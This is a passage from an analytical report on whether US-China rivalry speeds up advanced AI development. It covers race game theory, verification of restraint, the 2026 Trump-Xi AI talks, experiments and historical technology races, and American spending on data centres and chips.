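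The value of joint restraint also matters a great deal. In Katzke and Futerman's example, America considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control of superintelligence. This makes C zero in the simplified game, so racing alone is worth 0.85, well above the 0.5 for joint restraint. Their conclusion can still hold because they assume that states want security, not dominance. A state that wants security might value a world without superintelligence at 0.9. It would then hold back if it trusted its rival, even with C at zero, while a government that wants to dominate the world would still race.

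Now suppose two racing states are more dangerous than one. If each has a separate 15% chance of causing the catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.85², or about 28%. Racing against a rival that is also racing is worth about 0.36 − 0.28C, while holding back is still worth −0.15C. The catastrophe no longer cancels out of the comparison, because a state that holds back makes the world safer even if its rival races. Once C is above about 2.8, it is better to hold back whatever the rival does.

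| Cost of catastrophe (C) | A second racer adds no risk | A second racer adds a separate 15% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2.3 | Prisoner's dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 2.3 to 2.8 | Trust dilemma | Trust dilemma |
| Above 2.8 | Trust dilemma | Each holds back whatever the other does |

Tan and the others disagree largely about whether a state can reduce the danger by holding back alone. In the model of Roussel and colleagues it can, but for a different reason. Only the winner's AI can be dangerous in their model. A state that pauses while its rival races still wins 18% of the time in the first row of their table, and its AI is then safe. If a state that paused alone never won, their threshold for a joint pause would be 2.3, as in the simplified game, and no catastrophe would be bad enough to make a state pause alone.

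A second racer adds no risk if the first superintelligence can stop anyone from building another, which is an extreme form of decisive strategic advantage. If that advantage is doubtful, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue, the losing state may still finish a dangerous system, so holding back does reduce the danger. But two systems built with similar methods might fail for the same reason, so their risks may not be independent. If a second racer raised the total risk only from 15% to 20%, a state should hold back alone only if C were above 8.

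### Checking that the other side has stopped

In the trust dilemma, whether a state should hold back depends on how sure it is that its rival will. If a second racer adds no risk, the state needs to be at least 81% sure when C is 3, but only 27% sure when C is 10. Katzke and Futerman are therefore right that inspections don't have to be perfect and that they can be less reliable when a race is more dangerous. But in a prisoner's dilemma, even perfect information isn't enough, because a state that knows its rival is holding back will race unless the rival would notice and race too.

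A country may also refuse an inspection that would prove it was keeping its promise if the inspection would expose its military secrets. Katzke and Futerman cite work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who think this problem is the main reason arms control is so rare. Agreements work best when people can easily tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and when the technology isn't spread throughout the economy and the armed forces. AI in general meets neither condition.

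Katzke and Futerman think a project to build superintelligence would be easier to control, because it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices on chips could provide further evidence. Katzke and Futerman accept that control would become harder if developers could train a superintelligence across many sites or with much less compute.

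But companies also use the largest data centres to train commercial models and serve customers. Satellite images don't show whether the chips inside are training a commercial chatbot or a superintelligence, and the developers may not know in advance how capable the next model will be. So a workable agreement would probably have to limit every very large training run. That would slow commercial development too, and both governments would have to impose the limits on their own companies.

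Tan points out that monitoring can be dangerous near the end of a race. A state that learns its rival is years away can take its time, but one that is slightly behind and learns its rival is about to finish may deploy an unsafe system to avoid defeat. Tan would therefore combine monitoring with a promise to share the prize. In the example above, guaranteeing the other state 37.5% of the prize would be enough to stop the states from deploying before it was in their joint interest. Tan also considers making whoever deploys an unsafe system forfeit a large deposit, but a regulator could impose this on a company far more easily than on the United States or China.

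### The talks of 2026

Trump and Xi agreed at their Washington meeting in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. But Trump told reporters that America was "not going to be putting on brakes". He said it was at least a year ahead of China and added, "I'm not looking to open it up," although verifying that America was holding back would require some openness.

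In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings between the United States and China. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* reports that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in command. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after a warning.

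At the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Xi called on the two countries to always keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China's official account mentioned greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

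Bessent described the most specific result on television on 20 November. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. No written statement after the talks mentioned the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. It would also be hard to verify, because an outsider can't tell from watching a drone whether a person approved its attack.

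None of these measures limits how fast either country develops AI. The military agreement restricts how the two countries use AI, but they can still train models as powerful as they like. The incident channel would carry warnings after something had gone wrong. Testing before release could delay a model if a government required it, but the two sides have only said they will compare methods. Neither has promised to train less or to let the other check what it is training.

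Bessent separated the military agreement from what he called the "SI race". Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that he said America is ahead and "must stay ahead". He called Chinese models dangerous and argued that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. In Tan's model, too, a state that thinks its rival's AI is more dangerous than its own has an extra reason to go first. Trump's repeated remark that whoever wins AI wins doesn't suggest that he values joint restraint nearly as much as victory.

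The talks could still make restraint easier later, because officials who have warned each other honestly about accidents may be more willing to believe each other about training runs. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they would destroy trillions of dollars of value. Neither government would have much reason to slow down because of the other's promise until they agreed on what those regulations limited and how to verify compliance.

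## Experiments and earlier technology races

Models of races make assumptions about how competitors behave. Researchers have tested some of these assumptions by watching people compete in games and by studying scientists who race to publish. Earlier races between states also provide evidence, because governments spent real money on them and we know how they ended.

### A race between paired strangers

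Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* and paired them up to play a game. Each player ran an imaginary company competing with the other's for "technological supremacy". Han also co-wrote the earlier model in which developers choose between safe and unsafe work.

In each round, both players chose either a safe move, which took them one step forward, or an unsafe move, which took them 1.5 steps and earned more in that round. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which it had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever had gone further won a prize worth £2, or the players split it if they were level. But a winner who had made unsafe moves risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the game, a risk the loser didn't face. The more often the winner had chosen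 unsafe moves, the higher the risk, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

The table gives the average earnings, in the game's currency, of players who always make the same kind of move. The last column gives the share of unsafe moves in the actual experiment, from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Always unsafe, against a safe opponent | Unsafe moves in the experiment |
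|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 56% |

A player who always plays safe against an opponent who always plays unsafe earns only about 5. So at a maximum risk of 10%, a player earns more by playing unsafe, whatever the opponent does. At 60% and 90%, the choice between the two strategies is a trust dilemma, in which each player does best by matching the other.

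Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han registered their predictions that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's appetite for risk, measured by a choice between six gambles, would predict how they played. The results supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10% group later, and its players made unsafe moves somewhat more often. That difference was barely significant in a direct comparison and not significant in the main regressions, which covered 338 participants.

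The researchers then looked for patterns they hadn't predicted. The clearest was that people tended to choose an unsafe move after their opponent had just made one. In one version of the analysis, an opponent's unsafe move multiplied the odds of an unsafe response by about 2.4. This behavior fits a trust dilemma, but the effect was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance in the model the researchers had registered in advance.

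The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is weaker. In the most detailed version of the analysis, when both players had just made safe moves, the one who was behind was more likely to make an unsafe move next. This effect was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out each player's first move. In two simpler versions, players who were ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose unsafe moves, possibly because unsafe moves are how players get ahead.

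Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which players copy whoever earns more. It reproduces the gap between the 10% group and the others, but the researchers chose its four strategies after seeing how people had played, so the match isn't an independent test of the model.

The experiment can't measure the effect of competition, because every participant was in a race and nobody faced the same choices without an opponent. Unsafe moves also didn't end a game any sooner, since each game ended at random however fast the players had gone. The experiment therefore provides some evidence that carelessness spreads between rivals, but none about how much time rivalry saves.

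### Role-played crises

In the game Intelligence Rising, players act as the leaders of governments and AI companies while AI becomes more powerful. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues described 43 games played over four years in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). They found that races made the simulated world less stable. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them hold, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game.

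These are the impressions of people who ran the game, not experimental results, and the researchers had no comparison group of players without rivals. The designers also decide how much spending money or neglecting safety work speeds up progress, so when advanced AI arrives in the game depends partly on their rules. Such exercises may help officials notice a misunderstanding before it happens in a real crisis, but they can't measure how much sooner a race brings advanced AI.

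### Racing to publish

In *Race to the Bottom*, the economists Hill and Stein (2025) used a public database of protein structures to study how competition affects scientists' work. Teams of structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, often work on the same protein without knowing how far the others have got. The first team to publish gets more of the credit.

Hill and Stein counted a project as a race if a second team had already submitted the same or a very similar protein when the first team's version came out. About 8% of the structures from ordinary laboratories met this definition. But fear of a rival makes a scientist hurry whether or not the rival exists. So Hill and Stein also used what was known about each protein beforehand to estimate the project's potential, meaning how often other scientists were likely to cite it. Projects near the top of the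 range were about 60% more likely to end in a race than those near the bottom.

Scientists finished the high-potential projects about two and a half months sooner, an 11% reduction in completion time. The quality of the structures, meaning their detail and accuracy, was 0.7 standard deviations lower, enough to move an average structure down to roughly the bottom quarter.

Important proteins might be harder to work on. To account for this, Hill and Stein looked at research groups whose mission is to map as many proteins as possible. These groups publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures, so they have less reason to race, and they spent slightly longer on high-potential proteins. Measured against these groups, competition shortened the work by over four months, or 20%, and lowered quality by 0.4 standard deviations.

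The effect on quality is more certain than the effect on speed. When Hill and Stein compared only projects led by the same scientist, the time saved was smaller and no longer statistically significant, while the loss of quality remained. The database also covers only the time between collecting the X-ray data and submitting the structure. It leaves out growing the protein crystals, which can take the longest.

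Hill and Stein then ran a survey experiment with 309 structural biologists. They asked them to imagine having some early results, and told a random half that a rival was almost certainly doing similar work and the other half that a rival was unlikely. Those with a likely rival expected to finish in 11 months on average, compared with 17 for the others, and planned slightly fewer checks. Scientists in other fields also said they would hurry. People may not do what they say in a survey, but random assignment rules out that the competitive projects were different to begin with.

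This is much closer to a test of acceleration than the online game, because it compares how long similar people take with more and less competition. If rivalry had the same effect on the last six months of work on an AI model, a 20% reduction would bring the release forward by about five weeks. But rivalry between states could have a larger effect, because leaders may believe that the loser faces domination, whereas scientists who lose a race still get most of the reward. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), Hill and Stein found that scientists who lose a race receive 21% fewer citations.

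Hurrying can also delay the result that people need. Researchers usually can't use a poor protein structure to design a drug, and improving one often means starting almost from scratch. Hill and Stein found that when another team improved a structure, it took 3.1 years on average. They estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. Similarly, an AI race could bring the first system that counts as AGI sooner while delaying one that people can safely use.

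### The atomic bomb

The biologists sped up by spending less time on each project. Governments can also speed up a technology by paying for more work on it. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost the United States about $2 billion by the end of 1945, or roughly $35 billion at today's prices.

The American atomic bomb project began with fear of a German bomb. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter telling President Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from Czech mines. But the government's first grant for uranium research was only $6,000. The large sums came after British scientists reported in 1941 that a bomb was feasible and could be ready by the end of 1943.

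Germany was not close to building an atomic bomb and never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction. In early 1942 its army decided that a bomb wouldn't come in time to affect the war and gave up control of the research. That summer the US Army took over the American project. The German programme had a budget of about 8 million reichsmarks, or $2 million, a thousandth of what America spent.

A peacetime government would be very unlikely to spend $2 billion on a weapon that might not work, so the war with Germany probably brought the atomic bomb forward by years. But the United States was fighting a war as well as racing to build the bomb, and its leaders would have wanted such a weapon even if they had been sure that Germany wasn't building one.

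In the race modelled by Fudenberg and colleagues, a leader slows down once nobody can catch it. In late 1944, American investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany, their rival in the race for an atomic bomb, was nowhere near having one. Germany surrendered in May 1945. Yet Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory at Los Alamos, later testified that his staff had never worked harder than after the surrender. They tested a bomb that July, while the United States was still at war with Japan.

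The American project also helped the Soviet Union, whose spies took bomb designs from Los Alamos. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, about four years before the date American intelligence had thought most likely. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, key ideas would leak and rival AI projects would stay close behind. A leader that speeds up its own AI work may therefore also help its rival reach advanced AI sooner.

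### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a rocket designed to carry nuclear warheads to America. An American intelligence estimate of August 1958 warned that the Soviets could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in his presidential campaign. By September 1961, after studying satellite photographs, analysts had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, still more than the true number of about four.

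In 1961 Kennedy added about $6 billion to a defence budget of just over $40 billion. The missile gap can't explain all of the increase, because more than half was a response to a crisis over Berlin. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had also told reporters within weeks of taking office that there was no gap. Still, officials were unsure how many missiles the Soviets might build next, and America later deployed 1,000 of its new Minuteman missiles. McNamara said in 1967 that with better information about Soviet plans, America would not have needed to build such a large arsenal.

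The missile gap scare had much less effect on when America first had intercontinental missiles. The government had made developing them a top priority by 1955, two years before Sputnik, and the first entered service in 1959. Fear of the Soviet Union was behind that earlier decision too, so the rivalry as a whole probably brought the technology forward. But the scare itself mainly led America to build more missiles. A false alarm about Chinese AI could likewise lead the Pentagon to buy many more copies of existing systems without bringing AGI much closer.

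### The Moon landing

The race to the Moon is the clearest case of rivalry changing when a technology arrived. Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space on 12 April 1961. Eight days later Kennedy asked his vice president whether there was any space programme America could win. On 25 May he asked Congress to commit to landing a man on the Moon by the end of the decade. NASA's annual spending rose from about $0.7 billion in 1961 to $5.9 billion in 1966. The Apollo programme cost about $25 billion in all, or roughly $250 billion at today's prices.

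In a recorded meeting in November 1962, Kennedy told the head of NASA that the reason to spend so much was to get to the Moon before the Russians. "I'm not that interested in space," he added. He was speaking in private to a man who wanted more money for other space research, so he probably wasn't citing a rival to justify something he wanted anyway, as officials often do.

Before the race to the Moon began, American planners expected a later landing. NASA's long-range plan of 1959 put it some time after 1970, and in December 1960 a panel of President Eisenhower's science advisers suggested about 1975. Neil Armstrong landed in July 1969, so the race probably brought the landing forward by about six years from the panel's date. It may have made a much bigger difference, because Eisenhower didn't want to pay for a landing at all. After December 1972 nobody walked on the Moon for over half a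 century, even though NASA already knew how to get there.

In 1961 the Soviet Union was ahead in putting people into orbit, but it was not close to landing anyone on the Moon. Its leaders approved a landing only in August 1964, and all four test flights of its giant N1 rocket failed between 1969 and 1972. The American programme had a serious setback too. In January 1967 a fire during a ground test killed three astronauts, and NASA launched nobody for the next 20 months. Haste may have contributed to the fire, and if so, it also delayed the programme.

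### What carries over to AI

In each case, American leaders feared a rival that turned out to be further behind than they thought. A race can therefore speed up American AI even if Chinese leaders aren't trying to reach AGI first. A mistake about a rival's AI might also last longer than the mistaken belief in a missile gap did. Satellites could count missile launchers, but Hatz notes that critics of the nuclear analogy think AI is hard to detect because it is digital.

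Prestige may also matter in the AI race. Hatz cites work by Barnhart on its role in the space race and its possible role in the rivalry with China. A government that wants the prestige of being first has a reason to hurry even if being first brings no military advantage. But people will probably disagree about whether a system is AGI, so two governments could both claim to have won, whereas everyone could see who had landed a man on the Moon.

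Money sped up the Manhattan Project because it let scientists try several methods at once. The project built separate plants to enrich uranium in different ways, as well as reactors to make plutonium, because nobody knew which method would work. AI companies with more chips can also run more experiments at once. This helps if one of the methods they already know leads to AGI, but less if they are all missing the same idea.

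These races are also famous partly because America succeeded. In 1982 Japan began a national project to build "fifth generation" computers that could reason, and many Americans feared losing their lead in computing. The US government responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over the next decade on AI and the computers to run it. Neither project came close to building a machine with general intelligence. Rivalry increased the spending, but researchers didn't yet know how to build what the governments wanted.

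The biggest difference between the Moon race and the AI race is who pays. In 1961 a company had no way to make money by landing people on the Moon, so almost nobody would have paid for Apollo without competition from the Soviet Union. But private companies do most AI development, and they have customers. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes the American government's small part in building AI as a departure from how it developed nuclear weapons and space travel.

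Suppose, for illustration, that AGI requires a fixed amount of spending, which companies would provide over ten years without any state rivalry. If fear of China leads the government to add 10% to their annual spending, AGI arrives after about nine years. If total spending instead rises eightfold, as NASA's did between 1961 and 1966, AGI arrives after 15 months. Both figures overstate the time saved, because doubling the money rarely doubles the speed of research. But the government would have to spend several times as much as the companies to have an effect like Apollo's.

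That could change if the government took over the work. Hastings-Woodhouse advises a government project to keep the option of abandoning its goal if it finds it can't build AGI safely. The Manhattan Project suggests that stopping may be hard. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had joined it because he feared a German bomb, left in late 1944 once he knew there wouldn't be one, but almost all of his colleagues stayed.

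## American spending on chips, data centres and power

Rivalry with China could bring advanced AI sooner by making Americans spend more on chips, data centres and electricity. Since 2025 the Trump administration has offered AI companies land, faster permits and some money, and has usually given competition with China as a reason. But companies were already spending far more than the government, so much of the building might have happened anyway.

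### Permits and federal land

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 listed tasks for federal agencies but had no budget of its own. Trump signed an order the same day to speed up federal permits for large data centres and the power plants that serve them. The order helps most with projects that need federal permission, such as those on federal land. Most data centres are on private land, and their developers depend mainly on state and local officials.

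In April 2025, the Department of Energy identified 16 of its sites as possible locations for data centres, according to MeriTalk's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center Project*. WTOP News' *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant* (2026) and Rigzone's *DOE, Private Partners Launch $100B Data Center Project in Kentucky* describe two further projects.

| Site | Planned data centre | Progress in 2026 |
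|---|---|---|
| Paducah, Kentucky | 1.8 GW | Developer chosen in July, completion due in 2031 or 2032 |
| Portsmouth, Ohio | 10 GW | Announced in March, when planning of the power line's route had just begun |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | 1 GW | Contractor chosen in July to negotiate a lease |

WKMS's *$100B data center, gas-fired power plant to be developed around Paducah* (2026) reports that Congressman Andy Barr told a crowd at Paducah, where the government once enriched uranium, that the site "will now help America win the AI race" with China. But private investors are paying the project's full $100 billion cost. The government is supplying the site, which already has power lines, water and roads, and the investors say this will let them start work much sooner.

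Probably none of these sites has added any compute yet. Building on this land brings advanced AI sooner only if a data centre there starts running before the investors could have built one elsewhere. When the department announced the Paducah project, the developer was still talking to possible tenants. A campus that opens in 2031 will be too late to speed up AGI if Amodei is right that powerful AI is only a year or two away.

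SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis started much faster. It began operating in January 2026 on power from gas turbines and ran without the grid for most of a year, until the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, connected it around the end of November. The authority said the project would "help the US lead in Super Intelligence", according to Skidmore (2026), in *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center*. The connection should help SpaceX expand the campus from 1.2 to 1.7 GW.

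### The Genesis Mission

In November 2025 Trump created the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI, and compared it to the Manhattan Project. A year later, about 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to it, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, mentions reports that the programme is taking funds from other research, though its director, Darío Gil, disputes them.

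Gil told FedScoop that a lack of funding was limiting the mission. The White House had asked Congress for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, but both chambers rejected the request. A Senate committee proposed at most $468 million for the mission's work across three of the department's offices. The rejection is evidently an exception to Samm Sacks's remark that you can get anything done in Washington by attaching the word China to it.

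The mission also pays mostly for using AI rather than for building more capable general-purpose models. Its largest recent awards, worth $159 million, went to 12 projects on subjects such as fusion, geothermal energy and the structure of RNA, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects*. One project aims to cut the time it takes to design some specialised chips from months to minutes, which might eventually help AI developers too. For now, companies are helping the mission instead, and have promised it $2.5 billion in computing time, access to their models and other support.

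### Defence contracts and chip factories

The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI software and data services to the armed forces, urged the government to spend more to counter China. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as America. During this period Scale won a Pentagon deal worth $249 million and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

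Little of this money goes to frontier models. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Together the contracts are worth at most $800 million, which Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta now collectively spend on equipment and buildings in about ten hours.

Chip factories have received much more. The CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion to subsidise them in the United States, partly because Congress feared depending on Taiwan, which China claims. The government promised up to $6.6 billion to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, for factories in Arizona, which have begun producing chips for Nvidia. American supply is now less exposed to a war over Taiwan. But the subsidy increases the world's supply of AI chips only to the extent that TSMC wouldn't otherwise have added the same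 capacity in Taiwan.

### Stargate

Trump launched Stargate at the White House in January 2025 with OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund. The companies said they would invest up to $500 billion of private money in American data centres over four years, starting with $100 billion. Trump called China a competitor and offered to use emergency declarations to help the companies get electricity.

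At the launch, Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said the first data centres were already under construction in Texas. So Trump's support can't have caused the project, though it may have helped the companies find lenders or get permits. OpenAI was using the first of these data centres, in Abilene, by September 2025.

Later sites have had problems with power. Kiến Thức's *Siêu dự án AI Stargate 500 tỷ USD mắc kẹt* reports that Oracle has sent the developers of a New Mexico campus a force majeure notice, a warning that events outside its control could delay the project. Oracle cited electricity supply and slow permits. The campus needs to generate up to 2.45 GW of its own power, and local people objected to the original plan for gas turbines and diesel generators because of their pollution and water use.

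This delay could matter. In September, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projected that by the end of 2028 the campus would have the computing capacity of 5.1 million Nvidia H100s, the standard chip for training AI in 2023. Trump's support hasn't yet solved the campus's electricity supply problems.

### Public and private money

Capital spending, or capex, is what a company spends on things it will use for years, such as chips and buildings. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta do most of the American spending on AI data centres. The table combines their accounts with the guidance that Fitzgerald (2026) collected in *Follow the CAPEX*.

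| Year | Capital spending of the four companies | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about $155 billion | roughly none |
| 2024 | about $250 billion | 61% |
| 2025 | about $410 billion | 64% |
| 2026 (planned) | $720–740 billion | about 78% |

In the third quarter of 2026 they spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. Their planned spending for the whole year rose from at least $640 billion in January to about $725 billion after the first quarter's results, and has barely changed since. Not all of this money goes to AI. Amazon's cloud business, for example, accounted for about two-thirds of the company's capital spending in the third quarter.

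They expect to spend more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend a combined trillion dollars. Bank of America estimates that the large cloud companies will spend as much as $1,163 billion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. SpaceX plans to spend $278 billion on its Colossus data centres in 2027, as Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* reports.

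The CHIPS Act subsidies, the Genesis commitments, the Pentagon's 2024 request and the defence contracts described above total less than $60 billion. If the government had paid it all out in 2026, it would have equalled about 8% of the four companies' capital spending. But the payments are spread over several years, and most have little to do with frontier models.

A tax law passed in July 2025 has probably done more for data centres than any of these programmes. It lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment from their taxable profits in the year they buy it. But Congress passed it for American business in general, so it can't be counted as a response to China.

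### Why the companies spend

Public money is small, so the size of this channel depends mostly on why the companies are spending. They tell shareholders that they are responding to customer demand. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts in October 2026, "We still have demand that exceeds supply." Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that revenue from Microsoft's Azure cloud service had grown by 48% in a year and that Google's cloud revenue had more than doubled. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called AI a "once in a lifetime opportunity" and said his company's cloud business could grow by more than 40% in each of the next two years. Fitzgerald counted no mentions of superintelligence by Amazon or Google.

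Companies talk about China much more when they address the government. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told a Senate committee in May 2025 that the race between America and China would be won by the country whose technology the rest of the world adopted most widely. According to Transformer, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its proposals for the AI Action Plan and cited it in support of every policy it asked for, including help with building data centres.

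Executives tell each audience what it wants to hear, so neither set of statements proves much, but the statements to investors are probably better evidence. Shareholders can sue a company that misleads them about its business, whereas it is hard to show that an executive's remarks about a race with China were insincere. Investors also judge spending by its returns, so beating China would be a poor justification to give them. Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13% the day after it reported its third-quarter results, partly because of its spending.

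Companies may also spend because they fear each other. Their enormous investment may not show that they expect AGI soon, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026). A company without such a forecast might still spend heavily if it thought that a competitor reaching AGI first would be a catastrophe. The largest companies also have few other investments as attractive as AI, so they might invest heavily in it whatever they believe about timelines.

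Sarma and colleagues offer this as a caution and don't try to measure it. They also don't say whether the competitor is American or Chinese, but for Google or Microsoft the most immediate threat comes from other American companies. If OpenAI built a much better model, it could take Google's search users within months. A Chinese company would find that harder, since many American businesses and government agencies wouldn't trust it with their data. In July 2024, before DeepSeek released R1, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that the risk of investing too little was far greater than the risk of investing too much.

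*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) suggests another motive that doesn't involve China. It argues that vague promises of AGI attract venture capital, which in turn makes the promises look more credible. This may explain some of the money that start-ups raise. It is less convincing as an explanation of Microsoft's spending, because Microsoft has paying customers waiting for capacity.

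The Information Technology Industry Council, which represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft among others, has opposed tighter controls on exports to China, according to Transformer. Companies that were building data centres mainly to stay ahead of China would have good reason to support such controls. Microsoft did back a bill in late 2025 that would have restricted Nvidia's sales to China, but the bill would also have given American customers such as Microsoft priority in buying chips.

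### What happened after DeepSeek R1

The release of DeepSeek R1 on 20 January 2025 provides a rough test of the companies' motives. If fear of China drives their spending, they should have planned to spend more afterwards. But DeepSeek had apparently built a very good model cheaply, which was a reason to spend less. On 27 January Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value as investors wondered whether anyone would still need so many chips.

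None of the four companies cut its spending plans. R1 can't have had much effect on Microsoft's or Meta's. Microsoft announced on 3 January, before R1's release, that it would spend $80 billion on AI data centres in the financial year to June, and Meta announced a budget of $60–65 billion on 24 January, four days after the release. In early February, Alphabet said it would spend about $75 billion in 2025, up from $52.5 billion, and Amazon said it would spend about $100 billion, up from $83 billion. Alphabet and Amazon had time to react to R1, but both said they were short of capacity for their cloud customers.

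After R1, Mark Zuckerberg told Meta's investors that it was important for the world's standard open-source model to be American. He gave this as a reason for publishing Meta's models, not for the size of its budget.

The yearly totals also show no clear effect from R1. Spending grew by 64% in 2025, barely faster than the 61% growth in 2024. This is only weak evidence that R1 had no effect, because it could have frightened companies into spending more while also persuading them that they needed fewer chips, and the two effects might have cancelled out. Comparing the two years also can't detect the effect of a fear of China that companies already had before R1.

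The timing of the four companies' spending fits commercial rivalry much better than state rivalry. American officials had been talking about an AI race with China since 2017, and the sweeping export controls came in October 2022, but the companies' total spending was about the same in 2023 as in 2022. It rose sharply in 2024, after ChatGPT had shown that people would pay for AI and that a small American company could threaten Google.

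Most American spending on chips, data centres and power would probably have happened without any rivalry between the US and Chinese governments. The rivalry may have added some, through cheap federal land or lenders' confidence that Washington wants the data centres built, but nobody has measured how much.

### What money can't quickly buy

Even where the rivalry brings in more money, that money may not buy much more compute. Microsoft had both the money and the customers, but in October it cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity it had ordered.

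Memory chips are among the parts in short supply. AI processors need a kind called high-bandwidth memory, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. SK Hynix said in October 2025 that it had already sold its entire output for 2026. A new factory takes years to build, so for now higher bids mostly raise the price. Capital spending is therefore growing faster than compute.

Developers in Texas have asked for hundreds of gigawatts of power for data centres, according to Kiến Thức, far more than the state's grid can supply. Many developers now build their own gas plants, as SpaceX did in Memphis. Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* reports that OpenAI's Stargate campus in Shackelford County has a permit for 620 gas engines totalling about 2.6 GW. The campus's first permit covered less than half of the power it needs.

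Texas issued that permit in late 2026, after two months without approving any gas plants for data centres. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa had campaigned on pausing all data-centre permits until the state had new safeguards, but she says she can't stop projects that already have permits. In Memphis, the NAACP and environmental groups threatened to sue over 27 turbines that they said had no permits. OpenAI is considering calling data centres "compute campuses" to win people over, according to *OpenAI wants to rebrand data centers as 'compute campuses'* (Hale, 2026).

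Supporters of the build-out have also invoked China to discredit this opposition. Transformer reports that Doug Kelly, who runs the American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, claims that Chinese propaganda is behind a coordinated effort to turn Americans against data centres. But people who live beside gas plants have their own reasons to object, such as the noise.

The federal government could probably speed up AI development more by getting projects connected to the grid a year earlier than by adding a few billion dollars to companies' spending. But states hold much of the authority over these connections. Even at Paducah, where the project is on federal land and has the Energy Secretary's support, Kentucky regulators must approve the agreement to supply electricity.

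## Testing, regulation and pauses under competitive pressure

Rivalry could also bring advanced AI sooner without anyone spending more. Fear of a rival might make companies test less, governments regulate less, or both continue when they would otherwise have waited. Cutting back on these precautions saves at most the time they would have taken, which for some of them is very little.

### What holds up a release

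OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets rules for models with two levels of dangerous capability. A "High" model could, for example, help someone with basic training make a known biological weapon, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A "Critical" model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new weapon, or break into well-defended computer systems without human help. Such a model needs safeguards even during development, and OpenAI says it will halt development until it has specified them.

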